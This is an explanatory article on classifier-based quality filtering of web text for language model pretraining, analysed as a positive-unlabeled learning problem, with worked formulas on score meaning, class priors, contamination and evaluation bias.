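# Quality filters for language model training data as a positive-unlabeled learning problem

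## How web text is filtered by a classifier

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a large language model, developers train the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict each token from the ones before it. Most of this text comes from the open web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages crawled over many years. Developers discard most of the crawled text. One of their main tools for this is the quality filter, a small classifier that scores each page to decide whether it enters the training data.

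For many of these filters, nobody labeled any pages as bad. The developers take text they trust, such as Wikipedia articles, and train the classifier to tell it from ordinary web text. But ordinary web text includes plenty of good writing, so the supposedly bad examples are of unknown quality. Statisticians call this positive-unlabeled learning. The lack of labeled bad examples limits what the filter's score can mean and helps explain which pages the filter discards.

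Much of the web consists of heavily copied boilerplate such as privacy policies, along with page code, pornography and hate speech, according to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* by Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022). Classifiers do only part of the filtering. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model of that name, describes a collection that began with 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules about length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language removed 84.6% of them, and removing duplicates cut the remaining 38.8 billion to 9.7 billion. The team then applied its quality classifier to these documents, which were about 4% of the original collection.

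The *pool* is the large body of web text from which developers select training documents. They nearly always do some cleaning before applying a classifier, so the pool it filters is rarely raw web text.

### The recipe

Developers all use much the same procedure. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes it clearly in general terms, and most published filters fit that description.

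The developer first chooses a *reference corpus*, the trusted text that will serve as positive examples. This corpus represents the kind of text the developer wants more of, and it is usually much too small to train a language model on.

Next the developers draw a random sample of the pool and label all of it negative, without anyone reading the pages. In *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) built filters for 20 languages, using up to 80,000 positive documents and an equal number of random web pages for each language. They label the random pages negative on the explicit assumption that most pages in the crawl are not well structured or rich in knowledge. That may well be true, but it leaves open how many pages are exceptions.

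A classifier needs each document as a list of numbers. The oldest method counts words or n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A hash function assigns each of them to one of a fixed number of slots, and the document becomes a row of counts. fastText, a free library that many current filters use, learns a short vector for every word and n-gram, averages these vectors over the document and passes the average to a linear classifier. The method that takes the most computation uses an embedding, a vector that a neural network computes from the text in context. Messmer and her colleagues tried both fastText and embeddings. For the embeddings they used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual network with 279 million parameters. It turned the first 512 tokens of each page into 768 numbers, so later text did not affect the score.

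The developers then fit a binary classifier to the two sets of examples. In the simplest case, logistic regression, the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the document's list of features, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights so that s is close to 1 for documents from the reference corpus and close to 0 for documents from the pool.

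After training, the classifier assigns every document in the pool a *quality score*, which measures how strongly the document resembles the reference corpus as opposed to the pool. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) warns that "quality" in this sense is a classifier's prediction of usefulness for pretraining, a proxy for benchmark results and not a property of the document itself.

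The last step is to decide how much text to keep. Nait Saada and colleagues score part of the pool to estimate the distribution of scores, then set a cutoff that keeps a chosen fraction k of the pool, called the *keep rate*. If C(t) is the share of pool documents with a score of t or less, a document x with score s(x) is kept when C(s(x)) ≥ 1 − k. With k at 10%, a page must score at least as high as 90% of the pool. Because the rule ranks pages against each other, a page that passes in one pool can fail in a pool of higher-scoring pages. The choice of keep rate depends partly on how many tokens the developer needs, since a very low rate may leave too little text to train on without heavy repetition.

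Web text is filtered with such simple classifiers because they need less computing time. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a paper on a small model for phones and similar devices, estimates that a classifier based on a language model would need about 6,000 hours on graphics processors to filter 15 trillion tokens. fastText could filter the same amount in under 1,000 hours on a single server with 80 ordinary processors.

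### The GPT-3 filter

The best-known early example is OpenAI's filter for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced the model, reported that raw or lightly filtered Common Crawl tended to be of lower quality than curated datasets. OpenAI downloaded 41 monthly portions of the archive, covering 2016 to 2019, and filtering reduced them from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The filtered text made up 60% of GPT-3's training mixture.

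The classifier was a logistic regression on hashed word features. Its positive examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books from the web, and WebText, an earlier OpenAI dataset of pages linked from popular Reddit posts. Its negative examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl.

OpenAI released neither the data nor the classifier, so most of what outsiders know about the filter's behaviour comes from a reconstruction by Gururangan and colleagues. They took 80 million tokens each from Wikipedia, Books3 (a large collection of e-books) and OpenWebText (an open imitation of WebText). They then trained a classifier to distinguish these 240 million tokens from another 240 million taken from a September 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Like the original, their classifier split text at spaces and used hashing. They tried 100 random combinations of the remaining settings.

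On held-out text their classifier reached an accuracy of 91.7% and an F1 score of 90.4%. (F1 combines the share of the classifier's picks that are true positives with the share of all positives that it picks.) The held-out set contained about 72,000 documents from Common Crawl and 33,000 from the reference corpora, so a classifier that labelled every document "Common Crawl" would have been right about 69% of the time. The accuracy and F1 scores measure how well the classifier recognised where a document came from, so an excellent web page that it placed among the books and encyclopedia articles counted as an error.

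Brown and colleagues drew a random number for each document and kept the document if the number exceeded 1 minus its score, so low-scoring documents could also be kept. The numbers came from a Pareto distribution with the exponent α set to 9, which yields many small values and a few much larger ones. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes the same rule as a random threshold in place of a hard one.

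Which Pareto distribution this was makes all the difference. The function that OpenAI called belongs to NumPy, a standard library for numerical work in Python, and it draws from the Lomax distribution, a Pareto distribution shifted so that it starts at zero. The classical version starts at one. With that version every draw would have exceeded 1 minus the score, and every page would have survived. For the shifted version, the probability that a draw exceeds a value t is (1 + t)^−α. Putting in t = 1 − s and α = 9 gives the chance that a page with score s survives:

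P(keep) = (1 + (1 − s))^−9 = (2 − s)^−9

| Quality score | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 1 | 100% |

Under this rule, a page with a score of 0.9 is more likely to be discarded than kept, even though the classifier places it firmly with the reference corpus. Of a million pages with a score of zero, about 2,000 are kept. Brown and colleagues chose the exponent to favour high-scoring documents while including some that looked unlike the reference corpus, and they matched it to the scores that their classifier gave to WebText. They reported that the reweighting lowered the model's prediction error on a range of text samples from outside the training distribution.

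*The Pile* (2021), which documents an open dataset of 800 gigabytes, describes a less strict use of the same rule. Its fastText filter used an exponent of 3, with OpenWebText2, a later imitation of WebText, as the reference corpus. This kept about 24% of the Common Crawl text, and the builders chose the exponent because it gave them the amount they needed. An exponent of 9 would have kept 6%, and an exponent of 1 would have kept 59%. With an exponent of 1, even a page with a score of zero has a 50% chance of being kept, so keeping only 59% overall implies that most pages scored low.

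### What serves as the reference corpus

GPT-3's reference corpus consisted mostly of edited prose: encyclopedia articles, books, and the news and blog pages that Reddit users liked. Several later filters, including those for Google's GLaM and PaLM, also relied on Wikipedia and books. For Meta's first LLaMA model, the positive examples were instead pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references, and the developers discarded any page that a linear classifier did not place in that group (*LLaMA*, 2023). Cited pages are ordinary web pages, so this reference corpus at least had the same format as the pool.

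In 2024 the reference corpus moved away from edited prose. *DataComp-LM* (2024), usually shortened to DCLM, presents a public testbed for comparing ways to select training data. After trying several candidates, DCLM settled on a fastText classifier and kept the top 10% of documents. The classifier's positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training chat assistants, and from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations and readers vote on the replies. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that this positive set consists mainly of questions with answers and instructions with responses, on a wide range of topics, rather than encyclopedic or book-style prose.

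Filters for other languages follow the same approach, partly because few collections cover enough languages. Messmer and colleagues combined the Aya datasets (prompts and completions in dozens of languages), OpenAssistant-2 (conversations with an assistant) and two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and Include. Developers also use these questions to test language models, so a filter that looks for similar text could let more test material into the training data. Messmer and colleagues did not train the language model on the questions directly, but they recognised this risk and examined its effect. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) added chats between people and GPT-4, further synthetic instructions, and questions with answers from Wikipedia. They raised the number of positive examples to 100,000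 per language and again used random web pages as the negatives.

| Filter | Positive examples | Negative examples | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Brown and colleagues) | WebText, Wikipedia, web books | Unfiltered Common Crawl | Random rule, exponent 9 |
| *The Pile* | OpenWebText2 | Common Crawl | Random rule, exponent 3 |
| *LLaMA* | Pages that Wikipedia cites | Random web pages | Pages that the classifier takes for references |
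| DCLM (*DataComp-LM*) | OpenHermes 2.5, Reddit explanations | Random pages from a cleaned crawl | Top 10% |
| FineWeb2-HQ (Messmer and colleagues) | Multilingual instructions, chats and exam questions | Random pages from FineWeb-2 | Top share, for example 10% |
| *MiniCPM4* | Instructions, Reddit explanations, textbooks, pages that a language model rated highly | Raw text from several web corpora | Scores above 0.5 |
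| *Olmo 3* | OpenHermes 2.5, Reddit explanations, two sets of chatbot conversations | 30 gigabytes of DCLM's web text | More text from higher score tiers |

The newer reference corpora resemble the tasks that developers give their models. Very few web pages look like a clear instruction followed by an answer, so the classifier has to rank pages by how closely they resemble text that is rare in the pool.

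### Source labels, judged labels and current practice

All the negative examples in the table, and nearly all the positive ones, have *source labels*, which record only where a document came from. A *judged label* comes from a person or a model that rated the document itself. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes the usual way to obtain judged labels. A large language model rates a sample of pages, typically from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learns to reproduce the ratings, because the large one would cost too much to run over a whole crawl. FineWeb-Edu, an English web dataset, is the standard example.

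The classifier can be very small. To filter Turkish text, *MoganBert-TR* (2026) first trained a mid-sized network on about 6,000 documents that a language model had scored. This network processed fewer than 100 documents a second. The paper then used about 480,000 of the network's keep-or-discard decisions to train a fastText classifier, which agreed with the network 94.4% of the time on new text and processed nearly 8,900 documents a second.

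Reports on recent open models describe the use of both kinds of label. Olmo 3, from December 2025, uses source labels and follows DCLM closely. However, its developers sorted the pool into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, and drew more heavily on the higher tiers instead of applying a single cutoff. About a third of the web documents in the pool, 3.15 billion of 9.67 billion, contributed text to the final mixture.

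The American company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model, in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection used a strong language model with a handwritten prompt to label several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not, then trained a small classifier on those labels. It also trained separate quality classifiers for science pages and for code, but used none for mathematics.

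Beam's figures also show how much a keep rate depends on where the count starts. Reflection began with 100.8 trillion tokens of English web text, excluding technical subjects. Removing near-duplicates left 47.0 trillion, and simple rules cut these to 14.9 trillion. The classifier kept 6.7 trillion, which is 45% of what reached it, compared with 10% for DCLM, but under 7% of the English text at the start. Reflection then repeated the best of the surviving tiers up to about twice during training. GPT-3's random rule could only thin out low-scoring pages, but repetition also gives extra weight to the highest-scoring ones, so how the classifier ranks good pages now matters as well as where it divides good from bad.

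## The quality score as a positive-unlabeled estimate

In ordinary binary classification, every training example is labeled positive or negative. In positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, only some of the positives are labeled, and every other example is unlabeled and may belong to either class. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020), a survey of the field, gives medical records as an example. The records list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but a patient whose record does not mention diabetes may still have it, because diabetes often goes undiagnosed.

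Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, encountered this problem in molecular biology. They had a database of more than 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes, and they wanted to find other proteins that belonged in it. Nobody keeps a list of proteins that don't belong, so the only candidates for negative examples were all other proteins, which included the missing ones. They drew 4,906 further records at random from a general protein database. An earlier manual check had found that 348 of them, about 7%, belonged in the specialised database. Developers of language models face the same difficulty with web text.

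PU learning is closely related to several other kinds of learning. In semi-supervised learning, some examples are also unlabeled, but the labeled ones include every class. One-class classification uses only positives. A one-class model of Wikipedia could learn that the word "the" is common in encyclopedia articles, but it would need a sample of the pool to learn that the word is common everywhere and so does little to distinguish those articles from other pages. Learning with noisy labels starts from examples of both classes, some of them mislabeled. PU learning can be treated as a special case of this in which some good pages are labeled negative but no bad pages are labeled positive.

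The crudest way to handle unlabeled examples is to treat them all as negatives. Bekker and Davis note that this assumption obviously does not hold, but that people often make it anyway because it lets them use standard methods. Developers build quality filters this way. PU learning theory shows that this does less harm than one might expect, as long as they use the scores only to rank pages.

### One sample or two

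PU data can come from a single random sample of the population, with labels on some of the positives in the sample. For web text, this would mean drawing a million random pages and having someone mark some of the good ones. Quality filters instead use two separate samples, one of positives and one of the whole population. Statisticians call this the case-control scheme. Nait Saada and colleagues describe the usual setup, with n documents from the reference corpus and n from the pool.

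Ecologists also often work with two samples. Wang, Samarasekara and Stone (2022), in *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, study records of where people have seen a species, such as those from museum collections. Ecologists compare these places with random locations where nobody knows whether the species lives. The random locations include some of the species' habitat, just as a random sample of the pool includes good pages.

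Elkan and Noto point out that a single sample gives more information than separate samples do, because it shows what fraction of the population is labeled. The size of a separate reference corpus doesn't show this, because the developer chooses it. Collecting 100,000 trusted documents, for example, doesn't indicate how many good pages are in the pool.

### The ideal score

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 100,000 documents from the reference corpus and 100,000 from the pool. Suppose also that documents with a particular set of features x make up 3% of the reference corpus and 1% of the pool. The training set then contains 3,000 of them labelled positive and 1,000 labelled negative. The classifier cannot tell these documents apart, so it must give all 4,000 the same score s. For logistic regression, the training penalty on them is

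−3,000 log s − 1,000 log(1 − s)

This is smallest when s = 3,000/4,000 = 0.75, so the best score is the fraction of such documents that came from the reference corpus.

In general, let p_ref(x) and p_pool(x) be the probabilities of the features x in the reference corpus and in the pool. Their quotient, r(x) = p_ref(x)/p_pool(x), is the *likelihood ratio*. With samples of equal size, the ideal score is

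s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x))

In the example, r is 3, which again gives a score of 0.75. The score increases with r, so ranking pages by score gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio.

Ranking pages by quality score differs from ranking them by how typical they are of the reference corpus. Suppose one kind of page makes up 5% of the reference corpus and 5% of the pool, while another makes up 0.1% of the reference corpus and 0.01% of the pool. The first kind is 50 times as common in the reference corpus, but its likelihood ratio is 1 and its score is 0.5, while the second kind has a ratio of 10 and a score of 0.91. Nait Saada and colleagues describe the filter as trading off closeness to the reference corpus against distance from the pool.

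A different comparison sample therefore produces a different score, even if the reference corpus stays the same. Random web pages include many advertisements, menus and broken layouts, which a classifier can learn to reject without learning much about good writing. Turki and colleagues replaced these random pages with ones that an earlier quality classifier had placed between the 50th and 75th percentiles, which they describe as fluent but of little use. When the negatives are fluent too, features that mark a page as fluent no longer raise its score much. In French and Spanish, the replacement improved the benchmark results of models trained on the filtered text.

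The score also depends on the relative sizes of the two samples. With m pool documents for every reference document, the ideal score for a page with likelihood ratio r is r/(r + m). A page with a ratio of 3 scores 0.75 when m is 1 and 0.6 when m is 2. The order of the pages does not change, so a rule that keeps the top 10% selects the same pages. But GPT-3's random rule used the score itself, so doubling the pool sample from m = 1 to m = 2 would have cut this page's chance of being kept from 13% to 5%.

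A training set with equal numbers of tokens from each side can still have unequal numbers of documents. Gururangan and colleagues balanced the tokens when they reconstructed the GPT-3 filter, but web pages are shorter than books, and their held-out data contained about 2.2 web documents for every reference document. If the training data had the same proportions, the ideal score for a page equally common on both sides was about 0.31 rather than 0.5.

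### From resemblance to quality

So far the score measures only where a document probably came from. Connecting it with quality requires an assumption about how the reference corpus was chosen from all good text. Elkan and Noto made explicit the assumption, which earlier work had used but not always stated, that the labelled positives are *selected completely at random* (SCAR). Under SCAR, every good document has the same chance of entering the reference corpus, whatever its features. In the notation of Bekker and Davis, the labelling propensity e(x), the probability that a good document with features x is labelled, is constant.

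Under SCAR, the reference corpus is a random sample of good text, so p_ref(x) equals p(x | good), the probability of the features x among good documents. Let π be the class prior, the share of the pool that is good, and write p for p(good | x), the probability that a pool document with features x is good. Bayes' rule gives

p(x | good) = p · p_pool(x) / π

Dividing both sides by p_pool(x) gives r = p/π. The likelihood ratio is the page's chance of being good, measured against the average for the pool. Putting this into the formula for the ideal score gives

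s = (p/π) / (1 + p/π) = p / (p + π)

Wang and colleagues derive the same relation for species, in a form that also allows for different sample sizes. The table shows the scores in a pool where 30% of pages are good and in one where 5% are.

| Chance that the page is good (p) | Score if π = 0.3 | Score if π = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

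The score is not the probability that a page is good. In the richer pool, a page that is certain to be good scores only 0.77, the highest possible score. In the poorer pool, a page with a 10% chance of being good scores 0.67. If a developer cleans the pool before training the classifier, π goes up and the scores of the remaining pages go down, even though those pages have not changed.

The score exceeds 0.5 exactly when p exceeds π, so a cutoff of 0.5 keeps the pages that are more likely to be good than the average page in the pool. When π is 0.3, a page with a 31% chance of being good passes, although it is probably bad. To keep only pages that are more likely good than bad, the developer must raise the cutoff to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63. In a pool where 60% of pages are good, the corresponding cutoff is about 0.45.

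The ranking, however, is correct. For any fixed π, the score rises with p, so a page with a higher score has a better chance of being good. Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, give this as the reason that training on positives against unlabeled examples is reasonable. The ranking holds even if the reference corpus contains some bad documents, as long as good documents make up a larger share of it than of the pool and its good and bad documents are each random samples of their class. If 10% of the reference corpus is bad and π is 0.3, their equations give certainly good pages a score of 0.75 instead of 0.77 and certainly bad pages a score of 0.125 instead of 0, which narrows the range of scores but keeps their order.

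Elkan and Noto proved a parallel result for a single, partly labelled sample. There the classifier estimates the chance that a page has a label. A page has a label only if it is good and someone also picked it. Under SCAR, the chance of being picked is the same constant c for every good page, so

score = c · p

and dividing by c recovers the probability. The highest possible score is c. Elkan and Noto estimated c by averaging the classifier's scores on labelled examples that they had held out from training. In a simulation with 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, they labelled a fifth of the positives, so the true value was 0.2. Their estimate from just 20 held-out examples was 0.1928.

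When the two samples are the same size and the reference corpus is clean, a page's score s converts to its chance p of being good by p = π · s/(1 − s), which follows from the equations of Jain and colleagues. The developer must know π to use this formula. Dividing the score by a constant does not work because the relation between s and p is a curve. In the pool with π = 0.3, pages with scores of 0.25 and 0.75 have chances of 0.1 and 0.9 of being good, a ninefold difference where the scores differ threefold.

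### Why the scores do not reveal π

The two samples alone do not determine π. Suppose the highest likelihood ratio of any page is 3.33. If 30% of the pool is good, the best-scoring pages are certain to be good, but if only 15% is good, they have a 50% chance. Every page would have the same score in both cases, so the samples fit both equally well. Wang and colleagues explain that, without further information, ecologists with this kind of data can estimate only how much more likely a species is to be at one place than on average.

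One remedy is to assume that some pages are certainly good. The highest score is then 1/(1 + π), and the developer can solve for π. Wang and colleagues used the places with the top 10% of scores in simulations, because a single highest score is too noisy. This is a strong assumption for web text, because a page may have every visible mark of good writing and still be wrong or useless. Bekker and Davis mention the more direct option of estimating π from a smaller, fully labeled set of examples. For a filter, that would mean having people read a random sample of the pool and count the good pages.

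Developers who keep a fixed share of the pool do not need π to apply their cutoff, but without it they cannot tell how many good pages they discard or how many bad pages they keep. However well it ranks pages, a filter that keeps 10% of the pool will discard at least two thirds of the good ones if 30% of the pool is good. If only 5% is good, at least half of the pages it keeps will be bad.

Not knowing π also makes the classifier's accuracy hard to interpret. According to *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, training on positives against unlabeled examples gives an optimal classifier under mild conditions, but the usual measures of its performance are biased unless corrected with the class prior. If 30% of the pages in a pool are good, a filter that recognises good pages perfectly will classify those pages as reference pages, and each will count as an error.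 Its measured accuracy will be 85% on a test set with equal numbers of pages from the reference corpus and the pool.

If SCAR holds, the same reasoning puts an upper limit on π for the reconstructed GPT-3 filter. The classifier of Gururangan and colleagues had an accuracy of 91.7% on about 105,000 held-out documents, which is roughly 8,700 errors. Under SCAR, good web pages look just like reference documents, so the classifier could reach this accuracy only if there were few good pages. Even if all 8,700 errors were good pages from Common Crawl, they would make up only 12% of the 72,000 web documents. So either no more than about 12% of those pages were good, or the classifier could recognise reference documents by features unrelated to quality. The second explanation is at least plausible, because web pages carry menus and other clutter that books do not.

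### What the formula takes for granted

The formula s = p/(p + π) assumes that SCAR holds, that the classifier's output is close to the ideal score, and that a class of good documents exists. SCAR is doubtful for most filters, since nobody assembled Wikipedia or a set of chatbot instructions by drawing good documents at random.

How close a classifier comes to the ideal depends on its training and features. Elkan and Noto warn that their derivations apply only to well-calibrated classifiers, whose outputs are approximately correct probabilities. They count logistic regression among these, even when it cannot represent the true relationship exactly. Naive Bayes and support vector machines usually need a further step to turn their outputs into probabilities. Jain and colleagues show that calibration does not matter for ranking, because ranking uses only the order of the scores.

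Limited features are harder to fix. In these formulas, x is the classifier's input, which is often much less than the full page. For a filter that counts words, p is an average over all pages with the same word counts, and an accurate account of an event may use the same words as a false one. For the multilingual filters that embed only the first 512 tokens, p is an average over every possible continuation of those tokens. A filter may estimate this average perfectly and still be wrong about many individual pages.

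### What counts as good text

PU learning assumes that each example is either positive or not, regardless of whether it has been labeled. For example, a protein either belongs in the database or does not, even if nobody has checked. It is less clear that a web page is either good or not in this way, because developers and their critics use "good" in at least three senses.

If "good" means that a text comes from a trusted source, π is close to zero, because hardly any page in the pool comes from Wikipedia or a published book. The training labels are then almost all correct, and telling the two samples apart is an ordinary supervised task. But a filter that applied this definition strictly would discard nearly the whole pool. Developers use the trusted source to find other text they want, so they must mean something broader by "good".

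Good text could also mean text that readers rate highly. OpenAI's WebText used a version of this definition, with a threshold of three Reddit upvotes. Gururangan and colleagues compared their reconstructed filter with the factual reliability of news outlets, examiners' grades for English essays, and the Pulitzer Prize, and found that it agreed poorly with all three. These human standards also measure different things, and Gururangan and colleagues note that each has its own biases. For instance, readers are more likely to trust news that fits their politics, and a 2016 study cited in the paper found that 84% of Pulitzer Prizes since 1918 had gone to white authors.

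They conclude that there is "no simple, universal standard" of high-quality text. They argue that people use language models for many tasks, and writing that suits one may be wrong for another. Language also varies with region, class and social group, so choosing any text as the standard favors some people's way of writing over others'. In their view, no corpus is general-purpose, and a developer who calls one "high quality" has made a value judgement, often without saying so. They note that the GPT-3 paper gives Wikipedia as an example of a high-quality corpus but never defines the term.

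A developer can reply that filtering requires only a standard for a stated purpose, not a universal one. A team that builds a model to answer medical questions can ask doctors which pages would help. The doctors' answers define a positive class well enough for all the formulas above, even though a literary critic would have chosen other pages. Gururangan and colleagues largely accept this point. They write that the best training text may depend on the application, and they ask developers to document their criteria.

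The reply works well for a model with a narrow purpose. It is weaker for general-purpose models, which most of these filters serve, because their developers would have to decide how much each purpose counts. Someone who wants a model for both legal research and casual conversation needs two kinds of page, and how many of each to include cannot be worked out statistically. Gururangan and colleagues want developers to make this kind of value judgement openly.

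Many developers would define good text more practically, as text that improves the trained model. Developers can test this by experiment, although the answer still depends on which tests the model has to pass. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a related definition based on how easily models learn from the text.

Usefulness in this sense depends on the model as well as the page. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half of the tokens, and the strictest, the full DCLM procedure with its quality classifier, kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version, many of them with repeated passes over the text, and measured how well the models predicted text from three other datasets.

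For the smallest model tested, with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions gave better results than the unfiltered sample, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five. The samples were tiny by commercial standards, and the unfiltered sample's advantage appeared only after long training on a limited supply of text. Still, the same pages that were better left out for the small model were worth including for the larger ones. If "good" means useful for training, then p and π depend on the model and how long it is trained.

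## Good web pages labelled as negative examples

If 30% of the pool is good, a random sample of 100,000 pages contains about 30,000 good ones, and the developer labels them all negative. This is called *false-negative contamination*, and the harm it does depends on the classifier, the amount of training data and the rule that turns scores into a selection.

### Compressed scores, same ranking

The formula for the score implies that contamination preserves the ideal ranking under SCAR. It lowers the scores of all certainly good pages equally, so their order does not change.

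The table shows the ideal scores when π is 0.3 and the two samples are the same size. In the middle column, someone has checked that every negative example is bad. In the right-hand column, the negatives are random pages from the pool.

| Chance that the page is good | Score with checked negatives | Score with random pool pages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
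| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 |

Contamination compresses scores most at the upper end of the scale. The gap between a page with an even chance of being good and one that is certainly good shrinks from 0.30 to 0.14. A filter that keeps the top 10% of pages still selects the same ones.

The ranking of pages can stay the same even if some good pages are more likely than others to be labelled negative. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, for a broad range of such errors, ranking examples by their probability of being labelled positive gives the same order as ranking them by their true probability of being positive.

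These results apply to ideal scores. A real classifier's scores can be worse because its formula is too simple or it has too few training examples.

### Classifiers that are too simple

In a linear classifier such as logistic regression, each feature multiplies the odds (the chance that a page is labelled positive divided by the chance that it is labelled negative) by a fixed factor, whatever else is on the page. The ideal odds do not follow this pattern when some of the pages labelled negative are good. With positive and negative samples of equal size, the ideal odds are p/π, where p is the probability that the page is good and π is the share of good pages among those labelled negative. Because p cannot exceed 1, the odds cannot exceed 1/π, so further signs of quality can hardly raise the odds of a page that is almost certainly good.

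An invented example shows how this can lead a filter to reject good pages. Suppose full sentences and cited sources are equally good signs of quality. A page has a 10% chance of being good if it has neither, 90% if it has one, and 99.9% if it has both. Pages with cited sources usually have full sentences too, but an annotated list of links is an exception.

With correct labels, logistic regression would learn that each sign multiplies the odds that a page is good by 81, and it would rank the list of links equal to other pages with a 90% chance of being good. When trained against the pool, it learns that full sentences multiply the odds of a positive label by 9, because they raise the chance that a page is good from 10% to 90%. Cited sources appear almost only on pages that already have full sentences, where they raise that chance from 90% to 99.9%, so it learns a factor of only 1.11 for them.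 It therefore gives the list of links the same score as a page with an 11% chance of being good.

In *Different strategies of fitting logistic regression for positive and unlabelled data*, Teisseyre, Mielniczuk and Łazęcka analyse this mismatch for a single, partly labelled sample. They show that the logistic curve is the wrong shape for such labels, even when it would fit the true labels exactly, and that the model's weights shrink towards zero. If the features follow a normal distribution, or one from a somewhat larger family, all the weights shrink by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. Filters that use word counts have no such guarantee, because most words are absent from most pages and the counts are therefore far from normal. How many good pages real filters lose this way is an open question.

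### Too few examples

In a small training set, the classifier can also learn by chance to reject good pages. Suppose one kind of good page makes up 3 in 10,000 reference documents and 1 in 10,000 pool pages. With 10,000 documents on each side, the training set will contain about three of these pages as positives and one as a negative. But there is a 22% chance that at least as many appear among the negatives as among the positives, which leaves the classifier no basis for favouring them. With 100,000 documents on each side, that chance falls below one in a thousand. The multilingual filters of Messmer and Turki, with 80,000 to 100,000 positives per language, are therefore fairly safe from this error for pages this common, but not for much rarer ones.

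Tanaka, Ikami and Aizawa (2021), in *A Novel Perspective for Positive-Unlabeled Learning via Noisy Labels*, measured how wrong labels affect test error. They trained a network to sort newsgroup posts by topic, using 500 labelled positives and 6,000 unlabelled posts, about 56% of which were positive. Their method revises the labels during training. When every unlabelled post started as a negative, the test error averaged 15.9%. It fell to 13.1% when each started with a label of 0.56, the class prior. For photographs of vehicles and animals, the errors were much closer, at 10.2% and 9.8% respectively.

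Very flexible classifiers can also memorise the wrong labels. *Revisiting Sample Selection Approach to Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that a deep network ended up classifying all its unlabelled training images as negative, even with a corrected training objective. Memorisation matters less for a quality filter, because it trains on a tiny fraction of the billions of pages it has to score.

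### Fixed cutoffs

Compression does direct harm when a developer applies a fixed cutoff to the scores. If π is 0.3 and the two samples are the same size, even certainly good pages score only 0.77, so a cutoff of 0.8 would discard the entire pool. If the training set contained four pool pages for every reference document, the highest ideal score would be 0.45, and the usual cutoff of 0.5 would discard everything. For a single, partly labelled sample, where the highest score is c, Elkan and Noto lower the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.5c.

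GPT-3's random rule also depends on the score itself. If SCAR held, the two samples were the same size and 30% of the pool were good, the rule would keep only 15% of the pages that are certainly good. If 5% of the pool were good, it would keep 66% of them. With correct labels, these pages would score 1 and the rule would keep them all.

### Distorted test results

Developers often test a classifier on held-out documents from the same two sources, so the test labels are contaminated too. A common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

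In a contaminated test, the "negative" page is really bad with probability 1 − π. In that case, a good page outscores it with a probability equal to the true AUC. With probability π, the "negative" is another good page, and under SCAR each of the two is equally likely to score higher. This gives

measured AUC = (1 − π) · true AUC + π/2

If 30% of the web pages labelled negative are actually good (π = 0.3), a classifier with a true AUC of 0.95 has a measured AUC of 0.815, and even a perfect classifier reaches only 0.85. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* proves the formula behind these figures and a more general version for a reference corpus that contains some bad documents. If 10% of the reference corpus is bad, the measured AUC of the first classifier drops to 0.77.

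Within one pool, the better of two classifiers still has the higher measured AUC, although the difference between them shrinks. Between pools, the weaker classifier can have the higher measured AUC. For example, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.90 has a measured AUC of 0.86 in a pool where 10% of pages are good, while the stronger classifier has a measured AUC of 0.815 in the richer pool. This may mislead a developer who compares filters for different languages, or for the same crawl before and after cleaning.

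The same paper gives a formula for precision, the share of the selected pages that are good:

precision = π × (share of reference documents that pass) / (share of pool pages that pass)

Suppose a filter passes 30% of held-out reference documents and 10% of pool pages. If π, the share of good pages in the pool, is 0.3, then 90% of the pages the filter selects are good, but if π is 0.05, only 15% are. The developer can easily measure both pass rates but can't calculate the filter's precision from them without knowing π.

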